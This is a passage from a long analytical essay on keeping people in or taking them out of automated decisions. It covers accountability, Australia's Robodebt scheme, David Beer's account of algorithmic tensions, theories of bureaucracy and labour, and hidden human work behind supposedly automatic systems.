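An official who signs a decision can explain it to a court, apologise for it or lose her job over it. Without such an official, it may be unclear whether the office has decided anything. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, the tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt. A majority of the court held that he could not rely on the letter because no official had decided to waive the interest. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) quotes the dissenting judge's observation that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

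Accountability doesn't necessarily require a person to be involved in every case. Someone who signs hundreds of letters a day may take the blame for faults he had no way of seeing. The manager who bought the system, set its threshold and chose how many reviewers to employ had far more control. If the aim is for somebody to answer for the outcome, an office could name that manager as the person responsible and automate the individual decisions.

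Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer another reason, based on equality. They argue that people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves, whatever the effect on the quality of decisions. Jurors meet this condition because they may one day stand trial, which software never will. The argument works well for juries but is less convincing for a housing officer on a secure salary, who will probably never apply for housing support.

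### The workers' own interest

People who make decisions for a living have their own reasons to want to keep making them. Huq notes that an American nurses' union has run a campaign urging patients to insist on human medical judgement over technological assessment. The nurses' interest in their jobs and skills is legitimate and may coincide with what patients need, but the two are distinct. If a machine did the task better, keeping the nurse for her own sake would mean worse care for patients. A hospital could protect her in other ways, such as retraining.

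Preserving skill is a stronger reason to keep people in decisions, because skill also affects results. A caseworker who has not worked out a claim by hand for five years will struggle to do so when the system fails. An office that wants people who can step in during emergencies has to give them ordinary cases to practise on, including some the software could have handled.

Keeping the job does not always protect the worker. Solove and Matsumi cite the sociologist Karen Levy's research on American truck drivers. The drivers are still at the wheel, but technology meant to support them constantly monitors their bodies and behaviour. Levy describes the relationship between worker and machine as uneasy and confrontational.

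### Do people and machines mix?

One argument for keeping people in decisions is that it combines human judgement with the accuracy of machines. Legal scholars Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi call this the "Better Together Argument". They are sceptical of it, and equally sceptical of the "Awful Human Argument", that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement.

They mainly argue that using a machine changes the question being decided. In sentencing, software can estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. It cannot determine how to weigh that chance against mercy or the seriousness of the crime, and there is no correct sentence to check the answer against. But a risk score draws the judge's attention to reoffending, so although she still makes the decision, she may give reoffending more weight than she would have chosen to. The chance of reoffending also isn't fixed,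 since it depends partly on what happens to the defendant in prison.

Software also applies the same rule every time, whereas an official can depart from it. An official who rarely does so adds little, but one who often does so undermines the consistency for which the office bought the software. Solove and Matsumi complain that policymakers ask for human oversight without saying how to settle this conflict. In practice, officials are under pressure to agree with the software because they must justify departing from its score. Warnings may not help. In one experiment Solove and Matsumi cite, researchers gave people the cautions about COMPAS that the Wisconsin court had required, and found no significant effect on their decisions.

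Some of this goes too far. Solove and Matsumi suggest that inconsistency can soften human prejudice, because biased officials differ from one another. That may help a jobseeker who can try another employer, but not a claimant whose only caseworker dislikes her. The Swedish breast-screening trial is also a clear example of radiologists and software working well together, although doctors can eventually find out whether a cancer diagnosis was right. The warning applies best to decisions such as sentencing, where people disagree about what a good result would be. Even there, it is not an argument for removing people, since Solove and Matsumi think machines cannot make value judgements.

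### Looking human and being human

Most of these arguments assume that the person can affect the outcome. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate that question from whether a person *appears* to be involved. They count someone as in the loop if she has meaningful influence over particular cases, even if she only moves them up or down a queue. This gives four combinations:

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
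|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk announces a refusal that he cannot change |
| **Only a machine appears to be involved** | "Faux automation": hidden workers type up receipts for a "smart" scanning app | "Full automation": a lottery draw |

Designers call a feature "skeuomorphic" when it survives from an older product after losing its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. A chatbot that passes for a person is one example, but a real person can also be skeuomorphic. A vehicle registration clerk who won't accept an insurance card on a phone, and has no power to make an exception, gives the process only the appearance of human judgment. Nominal oversight creates the same appearance when the public hears that an official reviews every case.

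Making an automated decision look human wrongs people because they waste effort on someone who cannot help them. A claimant who sees a human face expects that a good argument might work, so she argues with the clerk instead of looking for a real route of appeal. She may also tell a human-seeming machine more than she would knowingly tell a company. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow for harmless cases, such as a care robot whose human manner comforts a patient.

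Faux automation misleads people in the other direction, by passing off human work as a machine's. Users of the expense app Expensify discovered in 2017 that workers hired online had been reading their receipts, some of which contained private information. People who would accept a machine reading their papers may object to a stranger doing so. The pretence can also hide poor pay and conditions, and it misdirects complaints. If users believe that software removed their post when a moderator did, they will demand better software, and nobody will look at the moderator's instructions.

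Both mismatches also harm public debate. Voters can't sensibly decide whether to automate a service if they don't know whether it is already automatic.

### What makes a decision seem fair?

Yurrita and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on how people see these arrangements. They recruited 232 people online, all in the Global North, and kept the 223 who passed two attention checks. Each read about a city looking for illegal holiday lets. In one version, software flagged a property and a civil servant used her own judgement to decide whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the software's output decided the matter and the owner was sent a warning. The researchers also varied whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether it drew on public registers or camera footage, which made eight versions.

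The participants then rated the decision-maker, either the software alone or the software and civil servant together, on ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Finally, they rated the fairness of the whole process.

Including the civil servant raised the ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity, though the researchers had not predicted the effect on integrity. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average benevolence rating was still negative with the civil servant, at −0.49, compared with −1.68 without her. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data made a significant difference to integrity ratings on its own.

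Each point of perceived ability was associated with a rise of 0.42 points in perceived fairness, and each point of perceived integrity with a rise of 0.63. Perceived benevolence had no significant effect once the other two were taken into account. This fits poorly with the version of the dignity argument that rests on human warmth. Participants seem to have thought the process fairer with a civil servant because they believed it was more competent and principled. But the researchers measured these beliefs without varying them separately, so the experiment can't establish that they caused the fairness ratings.

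Two earlier studies had found no significant difference between automated and mixed arrangements. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this is because the people in those studies only supervised the software, while the civil servant in their own study made the final decision. That fits the distinction between a switch and a gate. But their participants were reading a story about somebody else and had to trust that the civil servant was independent. A city could describe its process the same way, and perhaps get the same ratings, even if its officials signed every letter without reading it.

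### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looks like a clear case for putting people back into automated decisions. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, describes what happened.

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, calculated many payments fortnight by fortnight from the income people declared. It compared these declarations with tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. Under the older process, a mismatch was a reason to investigate, and an officer could ask the employer for the actual figures. Robodebt, which began in 2015, made recipients responsible for explaining the mismatch. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, Centrelink divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their real income.

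Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$13,000. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the system will calculate that Centrelink overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. It will bill her for A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

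The scheme therefore removed the officer who obtained the real figures. From 2016, an online system could also calculate and raise a debt without any officer checking it. Centrelink had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its height, the new system started about that many reviews every week.

In 2021 the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. It announced refunds in May 2020, paid another A$112 million to settle a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

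The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law based entitlement on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. Government lawyers raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention it. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. Averaging continued until November 2019. Two mothers told the Commission that their sons had taken their own lives after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The Commission referred several people for possible civil or criminal action.

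The older kind of human review would have prevented many of the false debts, because an officer would have used the student's payslips instead of the average and could have seen that she earned nothing while she was claiming. But a reviewer whose job was to confirm the system's calculation would have found that A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500 and approved the bill.

The scheme's history supports this. In its first phase, before the online system took over, staff processed the cases by hand but still used averaging. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. They could and did set aside the debts in the cases they heard. The department accepted those rulings without appealing but kept averaging everyone else's income.

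The scheme would also have failed under Huq's alternative, because a method that attributes false income to anyone with irregular work is badly calibrated. But someone would still have had to bring the case, and most recipients lacked the money and had no reason to suspect that the government's calculations were illegal. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, and a body to monitor and audit them. Such a body could examine the averaging rule itself, which officers checking individual debts had no authority to stop.

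## How do sociologists explain the two opposing pressures?

Organisations often take people out of a decision, or bring them back, without new evidence about which arrangement works better. Arguments about accuracy or dignity can help a benefits office decide what it should do, but they don't explain why offices automate when they do, or why some later advertise a human in the loop. Sociologists and historians have several explanations, most of them mainly about one of the two pressures. A recent book by the sociologist David Beer, of the University of York, is about the conflict between the two.

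### Two axes

In *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2023), Beer uses "algorithmic thinking" to cover both automated systems and what people believe and hope about them. In the opening chapter, *Introduction* (2023), he calls this thinking "tense" because competing forces shape it and people do not share one idea of progress. His cases include the art market, the smart home, financial technology and neural networks.

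In a review of David Beer's *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*, Ural (2023) explains that these forces act along two axes, one running from the human to the "humanless" and the other from the known to the unknown.

The housing office from the earlier example could be anywhere on this map. A caseworker who follows a published checklist is near the human and known ends. Her colleague who goes by instinct is also at the human end, but nobody can say how he decides. Software that applies the checklist is humanless and known, while a neural network trained on past decisions to score claims is humanless and largely unknown. The office might replace the colleague with the checklist software, then switch to the neural network, and then, after a run of bad refusals, have a caseworker sign everything the network recommends.

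Beer treats that last step as normal, whereas someone who sees automation as steady replacement would treat it as a temporary setback. Ural compares the movement he describes to a tide that goes out and comes back. One reason the movement reverses is that, as more firms boast of being automated, a rival can attract customers by offering them a person.

The second axis combines how much an organisation learns about people with how well anyone understands the software, and these can move in opposite directions. If the housing office swaps its checklist for a neural network, it may get better at predicting who will be in arrears next year but lose the ability to explain a refusal.

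### Security without people

Beer uses "posthuman security" to mean the promise that a system is safe because people cannot interfere with it. His main example is the blockchain, a record that many computers hold in identical copies. Each new block of entries includes a code calculated from the block before. If someone alters an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match, and the other computers reject the altered copy.

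An art buyer wants to know that a painting is authentic and that the seller owns it. She normally relies on dealers, experts and paper records, any of which may mislead her. With a blockchain record of past sales, she can trust a procedure instead. Ural reports Beer's view that people trust a blockchain because it runs by itself and keeps human intervention out. The blockchain is meant to move the buyer along both axes at once, towards the humanless and towards the known.

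The chapter on this idea, *The Pursuit of Posthuman Security* (2023), begins with a 2018 television advert for an automated home. The technology company Hdac said its platform was "smart and secure" thanks to blockchain, but the advert never explained what blockchain was or what it would do in the house. Beer concludes that "blockchain" had become a byword for security.

A blockchain can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true. If a dealer registers a forgery as a genuine painting, the blockchain will preserve the false entry. The buyer still has to trust whoever made the first entry, even though she no longer has to trust whoever keeps the record.

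### When automation seems to go too far

*Overstepping and the Navigation of the Perceived Limits of Algorithmic Thinking* (2023), Beer's chapter on the return of people to automated systems, opens with a full-page advert that the private bank Investec placed in the *Financial Times* in March 2020. The advert asked readers whether an algorithm or a human being would be more likely to grant them a mortgage.

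"Overstepping" means taking automation further than people will accept. Beer thinks the bank Investec wanted to use automation "without appearing to be too automated", not to reject it. The rush to automate had created an opening for firms to deliberately put people back. According to Ural's summary of the chapter, people return as quality control, which organisations present as a way to make decisions more precise.

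This perceived limit depends on what customers find alarming, which may have little to do with how often the software is wrong. In most of the studies that Meehl and Grove collected, specialists were no more accurate than a formula, so an organisation that says it is bringing people back to improve accuracy may be responding to its reputation more than to its error rate. The advert is also evidence only of how Investec wanted to look, not of whether a banker could override a score.

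### Knowing more and understanding less

Some of the pressure to remove people comes from the hope that machines will discover things no person could. Beer calls these imagined machines "super cognizers". The term echoes the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's use of "cognizer" for anything, living or technical, that can interpret information.

Ural's examples here are social media feeds and the surveillance of workers. A supervisor can watch a few people for part of the day, while software can log every keystroke in the building and compare each worker with all the others. Her employer may prefer the software even if she has made no mistakes, because she can't see enough.

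In *(Dreaming of) Super Cognizers and the Stretching of the Known* (2023), Beer uses research by Annette Markham to show how firmly people hold such expectations. Markham analysed eight public engagement experiments in which participants readily criticised digital platforms when prompted, but still saw the future those platforms promised as inevitable. An organisation that wants to automate will meet less resistance from people who feel this way, even if they dislike the plan. Beer adds that their expectations could change if someone helped them imagine alternatives.

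"Nonknowledge", a word Beer takes from the French writer Georges Bataille, concerns the unknown end of the axis. According to Ural, Beer uses it to examine how deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, makes decisions mysterious because its designers want it to need as little human intervention as possible. The chapter, *The Presences of Nonknowledge* (2023), starts from the Nobel laureate Leon Cooper's 1994 prediction that "reasoning machines" would arrive in the twenty-first century and help people solve problems too complex for human minds. Such a machine may also reason in ways that people cannot follow.

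Beer tells more of this history in The Conversation's *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*. In 1956 the mathematician Jack Cowan visited Wilfred Taylor in London to see a learning machine that Taylor had built by hand. Taylor could not explain how it worked, and Cowan decided that Taylor didn't really understand it himself. Decades later the psychologist David Rumelhart spent hours tinkering with neural networks on a computer and recalled that he and his colleague "didn't understand why they worked or why they didn't work". Researchers had modelled these systems on the brain, which was also poorly understood.

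Beer concludes from this that people have pursued the unknown as a fundamental part of neural networks from the start, and that they regard a more opaque system as more advanced. His evidence supports a weaker claim, that researchers built machines they did not understand. In the recollections, Rumelhart sounds frustrated by this rather than pleased. Other pioneers in the article wanted machines that could adapt to a changing world without instructions, and may have tolerated opacity to get them.

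Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, rejects the idea that there is a mystery. In a post for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Hill names Beer among those who say that nobody understands these systems. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a network performs, but they have trouble matching its internal numbers to human concepts, such as the wet nose by which a person might recognise a dog. Hill sees no reason to expect a match. People once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and nobody would expect a modern network to contain those.

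Hill's argument counts against the claim that these machines are mysterious by nature, but it does not help a claimant who wants to know why the office refused her. Even a complete, accurate list of the network's multiplications would be useless to her.

### The will to automate

Beer groups these ideas under the phrase "the will to automate". Ural traces it to the "will to know", the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a drive to turn more and more of life into an object of knowledge. This drive runs through institutions and does not depend on any one person's curiosity. By analogy, an organisation with a will to automate wants automation first and finds reasons for it afterwards, rather than starting with a problem and asking whether software would solve it. In *Conclusion* (2023), Beer writes that ideals of continual advancement are built into algorithmic systems, so the systems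 never settle into a final form.

This would explain how a company could sell a house by naming a technique that it never described. It is less useful for explaining why organisations differ, because a drive found everywhere is also found in organisations that keep their staff. The phrase also doesn't specify who wants the automation or what they gain from it. Historians and labour theorists give more definite answers.

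### Procedures as a defence

Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace the wish to remove human judgement to nineteenth-century science. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) opens with the physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes that falling drops make. He published neat, symmetrical figures, but when he photographed the splashes in 1894, he saw that they were irregular. He then looked back through his drawings and found many irregular splashes that he had dismissed as accidents and left out of the published figures.

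Daston and Galison call the ideal that had taken hold by then mechanical objectivity. It held that a scientist should let an apparatus or a fixed procedure produce the result and should not try to improve it. The ideal demanded self-restraint more than accuracy. Makers of scientific atlases would print a blurred photograph even when a drawing would have been more useful, because the drawing might reflect what the artist wanted to see. An office that holds this ideal would choose a formula over a caseworker even if the two were equally accurate.

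Daston and Galison also describe a return to expertise in the twentieth century, because many scientists found that the raw images and recordings their machines produced were of little use to anyone without experience. A 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings, for example, was designed to train the reader's eye instead of supplying a rule for diagnosis. Daston and Galison call this approach trained judgement.

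The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions distrusted by powerful outsiders adopt strict procedures. Their officials can then defend a decision by showing that they only applied the rule. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, built dams and flood defences, and a 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's estimates, the Corps made its rules for calculating them increasingly strict. French state engineers made similar calculations but could keep using their own judgement because they belonged to a secure and respected elite.

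American judges behave roughly as Porter would expect of a respected profession. The sociologist Angèle Christin found that judges often ignored, manipulated or openly criticised the risk scores that courts gave them, according to *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020). Christin connected this to the courts' reliance on precedent, which makes any new tool suspect until it has become part of legal tradition. Her finding supports Porter only modestly, because judges can legally disregard a score whether or not the public respects them.

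Porter's theory mainly explains why offices remove people from decisions, but it can also explain why they bring them back. Which they do depends on what outsiders distrust. If outsiders suspect caseworkers of favouritism, a fixed rule protects the office. After a scandal like Robodebt, they suspect the rule, and the office may then need to show that a person looked at the file.

### Who controls the work?

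Employers have more direct reasons to automate. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) traces the word "automation" to a 1948 article in *Business Week*, in which a Ford vice president used it to promote self-regulating factory machinery. On the political-economy view, automation has mostly been an attempt by managers to lower the cost of labour and increase their control over it.

Harry Braverman, an American writer and former coppersmith, made the classic case in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A skilled worker both plans a job and carries it out. Managers can move the planning to an office and leave the worker a series of simple steps. They can then pay less for the work and replace anyone who objects, and a machine can later take over the steps. Braverman thought this applied to clerks as much as to factory workers.

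The machine that gives managers the most control may not be the cheapest. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble compared two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. With record-playback, the machine recorded a machinist's movements while the machinist made the first part by hand, then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took the planning away from the shop floor. Numerical control also had a technical advantage, since it could cut complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to make by hand, and the US Air Force paid for much of its development. Workshops still needed experienced machinists beside the new machines to catch faulty programs.

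A benefits office has similar motives. Experienced caseworkers are expensive, and they can quietly soften a policy that senior officials want them to apply. The labour-control theory predicts that if such an office later needs people again, it will hire cheaper staff, give them targets and limit what they may change, rather than restore the old job.

The office may also pass the work on to people it doesn't pay. An essay in *Technology Ethics in Action* argues that automation has disguised growing administrative burdens, which fall on people as consumers, citizens and parents as well as workers. Robodebt fits this description because it left recipients to find the figures that officers had once obtained from employers.

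### Rules create new discretion

The French sociologist Michel Crozier offered a different explanation of why people reappear. For a 1964 book, he studied a clerical agency in Paris and a state-owned industrial monopoly. The monopoly's factories had rules for almost everything, but machine breakdowns were unpredictable. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines, so they could largely decide how and when to do it, which gave them power over the rest of the factory. The rules had concentrated discretion among the few people who could deal with what the rules did not cover.

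Pääkkönen and colleagues apply this to algorithms, using a distinction between risk and uncertainty. A risk has a probability that someone can calculate, such as the chance that a claimant with a certain record has undeclared income. Uncertainty concerns events whose probability nobody can calculate, including kinds of case that the designers never imagined. Organisations automate to turn uncertainties into risks, but some uncertainty always remains, and people gain discretion wherever it does.

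One of their examples is a Los Angeles system for allocating housing to homeless people, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks investigated. Applicants answered a standard questionnaire that covered private matters such as drug use. One algorithm scored their need for housing, and another matched them with available homes. The designers wanted a faster and more impartial process. But staff at different agencies judged the same applicants differently, depending on the applicant's attitude and the staff's own ideas of how the system should work. The algorithms formally made the decision, but they based it on what staff had entered.

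Another example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Software checks the work, and in practice the workers cannot override a rejection. They compare notes through informal channels to find out which answers the software will accept and which clients are reliable. Here the discretion has moved to people who have no official power at all, and it comes to them as extra unpaid work. (Studies of concealed labour describe many more such workers.)

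Crozier also described a vicious circle. When work surged at the Paris agency, its managers could respond only by enforcing the rules more strictly, which lowered morale and made the next crisis worse. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect a similar circle with algorithms. If the Los Angeles authorities blamed bad allocations on the ranking formula and refined it, they would leave the data entry unchanged, and the system would look even more automatic.

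This kind of return is less reassuring than the one in the Investec advert, because nobody decides that a person should check the result, and the people who gain influence may be neither qualified nor accountable. In Los Angeles, such people used their influence to impose their own views on homeless applicants. Even so, Pääkkönen and colleagues want designers to "cultivate" some uncertainty so that people can adapt a system to unexpected cases. For example, a judge might have to write down her own prediction before seeing the software's, and if the two differed widely, the judge and the software would both have to list reasons. They present this as an idea for research, not a tested recommendation. They also chose their three cases to show people making use of uncertainty, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't show how often it is true.

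### Was the human ever separate?

All these accounts describe people as leaving or returning to a system. Lucy Suchman and Louise Amoore question whether people and machines are separate enough for that description to make sense.

Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and could not hear them discussing what to do next. When it repeated an instruction, they couldn't tell whether to do the step again for the next page or whether they had made a mistake. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued that people work out what to do as they go along, so no plan can settle it all in advance. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she added that what a person or a machine can do depends on how they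 are connected, and that people draw the boundary between them in practice.

Amoore, a political geographer, discusses the human in the loop in *Cloud Ethics* (2020), using robotic surgery as one of her cases. Researchers train software on recordings of surgeons' movements, while surgeons who operate through a robot come to see and move differently. If a hospital then asks a surgeon to oversee the software, the robot has already partly shaped her skill, and the software already draws on the skill of other surgeons. For Amoore, there is no human judgement untouched by the system that someone could bring in from outside.

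The same would apply in the housing office. A caseworker who has spent three years reading claims in order of risk score has learned from the software what a "risky" claim looks like. If the office asks her to check the software's decisions, she will not have the same judgement she had before. She may look hard at the features the score emphasises and overlook the duplicated month of wages.

This is a good argument against assuming that a reviewer is independent, but a weaker one against putting people back into automated systems. An officer with the power to check the real figures could have stopped a false Robodebt bill, however much the software had influenced her. A court deciding who is liable must also draw a line between the person and the machine, even if a sociologist could show that the line is partly arbitrary.

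Beer accepts some of this. He thinks algorithms have become too enmeshed in social life for anyone to untangle them. He also says firms offering a human alternative to algorithms are usually offering another version of the same thing. But an axis from human to humanless still suggests that more of one means less of the other. In Suchman and Amoore's view, a hospital could add both surgeons and software, and the important change would be in how they work together.

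### What each account predicts

Suppose the housing office has replaced its caseworkers with scoring software, and a newspaper then reports hundreds of wrongful refusals. The sociological accounts lead to different expectations about what would happen next.

| Account | What to expect next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Porter | The office adopts whatever its critics trust. If they distrust the software, it shows them a human reviewer. | Respected institutions adopt rigid procedures as readily as distrusted ones. |
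| Braverman and Noble | The office hires reviewers on low pay, with targets and little power to override. | Employers freely choose skilled, well-paid reviewers when cheaper ones would do. |
| Crozier, as Pääkkönen and colleagues apply him | The office tightens its rules, and the people who enter data or maintain the software gain influence. | A complex system runs for years without anyone's discretion affecting its results. |
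| Suchman and Amoore | Returning caseworkers decide differently from before, because the scores have changed what they notice. | Experience with the scores makes no difference to how caseworkers judge a claim. |
| Beer | The office brings people back and advertises the fact, until another push to automate begins. | The office stays fully automatic, and the demand for people fades. |

Several of these could be true at once. The office might advertise a reviewer who has no influence while an unmentioned data-entry clerk has a lot. Beer would notice the reviewer, and Crozier would notice the clerk. They disagree about how people return to automated systems. Investec deliberately put its human on display, while the French factories gave their mechanics power without meaning to.

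Porter and the labour theorists make different predictions about where automation will come first. If managers mainly want to save money, a respected hospital with expensive radiologists has more to gain from automation than a distrusted welfare office with low-paid clerks. The reverse is true if they mainly want protection from suspicion. Comparing many organisations could separate the two motives, but a single case history usually can't, because managers rarely have only one reason and may not admit to the main one.

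### What the two axes cannot do

Beer's framework cannot predict which pressure will win in a particular case. It has no measure of how far an organisation has moved along either axis, and it does not specify what makes the movement reverse. It fits whether the housing office dismisses its caseworkers or rehires them, because whichever pressure wins can be called the stronger one afterwards. Overstepping has the same problem, because the limit lies wherever people perceive it and an observer can locate it only after they have reacted. In 2017, someone who knew only the two axes could not have predicted whether Robodebt's averaging would end that year, in 2019 (as it did) or never.

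Beer doubts that anyone could give a complete account of systems that change so quickly, so he studies the tensions around them. Ural, whose review contains almost no criticism, considers this attention to constant change the book's great strength. Other researchers have since used the idea of tensions to study deepfakes. The framework is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is not meant for prediction. For example, a researcher who hears that a service has become fully automatic can ask whether people are becoming involved in running it again, and who benefits from calling it fully automatic.

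The image of a tide is a bolder claim, and some history contradicts it. Passenger lifts once had operators, but most have run without them for decades, and hardly anyone wants the operators back. People still answer the lift's alarm and repair its motor, but if any remaining worker counts as a return, no example could disprove the claim. Beer's own forecast about neural networks also fits the image badly, because it describes movement in one direction. He expects AI to become harder to explain as its influence grows.

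The axes also don't distinguish adding a person from removing the machine, since both are moves towards the human end. An essay in *Technology Ethics in Action* uses the term "algorithmic silence" for deliberately excluding automated systems from human decisions, such as through bans on facial recognition. Under such a ban, police officers have no matches to check, but if a force keeps the software and hires a reviewer, the software still determines whose face the reviewer sees.

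## Where are the people in systems called automatic?

When an organisation automates a job, other people often take over parts of it. A taxi driver steers, but also keeps the car clean, wakes passengers who have fallen asleep and decides what to do when a fire engine blocks the road. In a driverless taxi, software steers. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker about the cleaning that people still do at Waymo, the American robotaxi company. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a Los Angeles passenger who dozed off on the way home and woke to find firefighters opening the door. The firefighters, who don't work for any taxi company, were doing part of a driver's job. When the software cannot interpret a situation on the road, it sends a question to someone in a remote operations centre.

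Researchers disagree about whether such work is a passing stage or a lasting part of automation.

### Work that passes to users

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who study computing and society, use the term "heteromation" for systems that hand critical tasks to their users and cannot run without them. *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* contrasts these systems with older automation, whose designers tried to keep people out at nearly every point. People whom older automation pushed out return as users of heteromated systems, often working for less money or none.

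*Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017), a post for the anthropology blog CASTAC, describes work that gives a company or other organisation something of economic value but earns the person doing it little or no pay. Examples include scanning your own groceries, writing customer reviews, helping with citizen science and doing small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The definition of heteromation covers people in very different situations. Someone on Mechanical Turk may depend on the money, while a player of Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins, may play for enjoyment and to help research. Both do work that a system needs, but only the first has an obvious complaint about wages. Not every hidden worker does badly, either. Writing on behalf of a driverless-truck company in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) said that the people who advise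 its trucks remotely are employees who can receive bonuses and shares. Heteromation tends to merge two separate questions: whether a system depends on someone and whether that person is treated fairly.

### At the checkout

*Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero, 2024) examines what people do around machines that are supposed to work by themselves. One of its two studies took place in two German supermarkets in 2019 and early 2020. Researchers watched customers at self-checkout terminals, student researchers tried the terminals themselves, and the team interviewed nine shoppers aged 20 to about 85.

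The automated checkout needed no cashier, but shoppers still did most of the steps themselves. They identified the goods, weighed them, scanned them and worked through the payment. Errors were routine even for regular users, who learned which alarms to expect and how to explain the problem to a clerk. The designers had imagined one customer using one machine, but shoppers asked each other for help. Two students who could not work out where to put their cash noticed a woman watching them and joked that she took them for thieves.

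The other study, based on interviews and a focus group with online moderators, also found that the system needs more skill than the employer recognises. One moderator said that you needed "nothing" but the language to get the job, yet team members depended on one another's knowledge of slang and local politics.

Katzenbach and colleagues call this work the "human fix" and argue that it is a permanent part of automation. Their observations show that the terminals needed people, but visits to two shops over a few months can't show that the terminals always will. They concede that they may have caught "a temporary moment of technological experimentation".

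The checkout also shows that the time saved depends on whose time one counts. Suppose a cashier takes two minutes to scan a basket while the customer waits. At a terminal, the customer takes three minutes to scan it, and one clerk looks after six terminals. The store now pays for half a minute of work per basket, a quarter of what it paid for before. Total human time, including the customer's, has fallen only from four minutes to three and a half.

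### Why new tasks keep appearing

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri explain why better software may not eliminate the tasks left over for people, a problem they call "the paradox of automation's last mile". Engineers automate the common cases, and the company sends the awkward ones to people working online. Their answers keep the service running and may also train the software to handle similar cases. Once it can, the company attempts something more ambitious, which creates new awkward cases.

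Gray and Suri give the example of Uber's identity check, which compares a driver's selfie with the photo on file. A driver who has shaved off his beard may fail the comparison, and a worker in another country then has a short time to decide whether the two pictures show the same man. This job didn't exist before Uber had software to compare faces. The driver and passenger will probably never know that the worker exists, which is why Gray and Suri call the work "ghost work".

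Their explanation differs from Crozier's account of the French factories, where mechanics gained power because machine breakdowns stayed unpredictable. Here the leftover tasks keep changing, and the people who do them usually have little power because a company can send the next photo to someone else. The argument gives a good reason to expect new tasks, but it doesn't establish that there will be as many new tasks as old ones or that the same people will get them.

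### Inside a start-up

The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky saw this process from inside a San Francisco firm he calls AllDone. Its website matched people who wanted a local service, such as cleaning or tutoring, with people who sold it. According to the University of Pennsylvania's magazine Omnia, he took a job there in exchange for permission to study the company. He stayed for 19 months in 2012 and 2013 and followed the firm through three phases of its development.

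In *Working Algorithms*, Shestakofsky (2017) found that two kinds of work grew up around AllDone's software. He calls the first computational labour, in which people support an algorithm or stand in for one. A large team of contractors in the Philippines processed information by hand, including tasks that users could easily have assumed were automated. The second was emotional labour, which meant helping users adapt to the system. A plumber who did not understand why the site had charged him wanted to talk to someone, and AllDone's phone staff calmed such people down and persuaded them to stay.

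The engineers' progress created more work for both the contractors and the phone staff. When the engineers brought more users to the site, the contractors had more requests to process, and when they changed how the site worked, the phone staff had to explain the change. Managers kept rearranging software and people as the company's aims changed, rather than concentrating on perfecting the algorithms until they could run without people. This made sense for a young firm because engineers' time was scarce and a contractor could start a new task long before anyone had written the code for it.

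In a post for CASTAC, Shestakofsky compares AllDone with Victorian industry, where new machines often expanded the use of human workers. The comparison counters the belief that machinery only eliminates jobs. The study is strong evidence of how work like that of AllDone's contractors arises, but much weaker evidence of how long it lasts. AllDone was growing fast and changing its plans, which are the conditions most likely to produce new tasks. A company that has settled on one service might automate the contractors' work later. Software has also improved greatly since 2013, and a language model could now attempt much of the routine sorting.

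### Who helps a driverless taxi?

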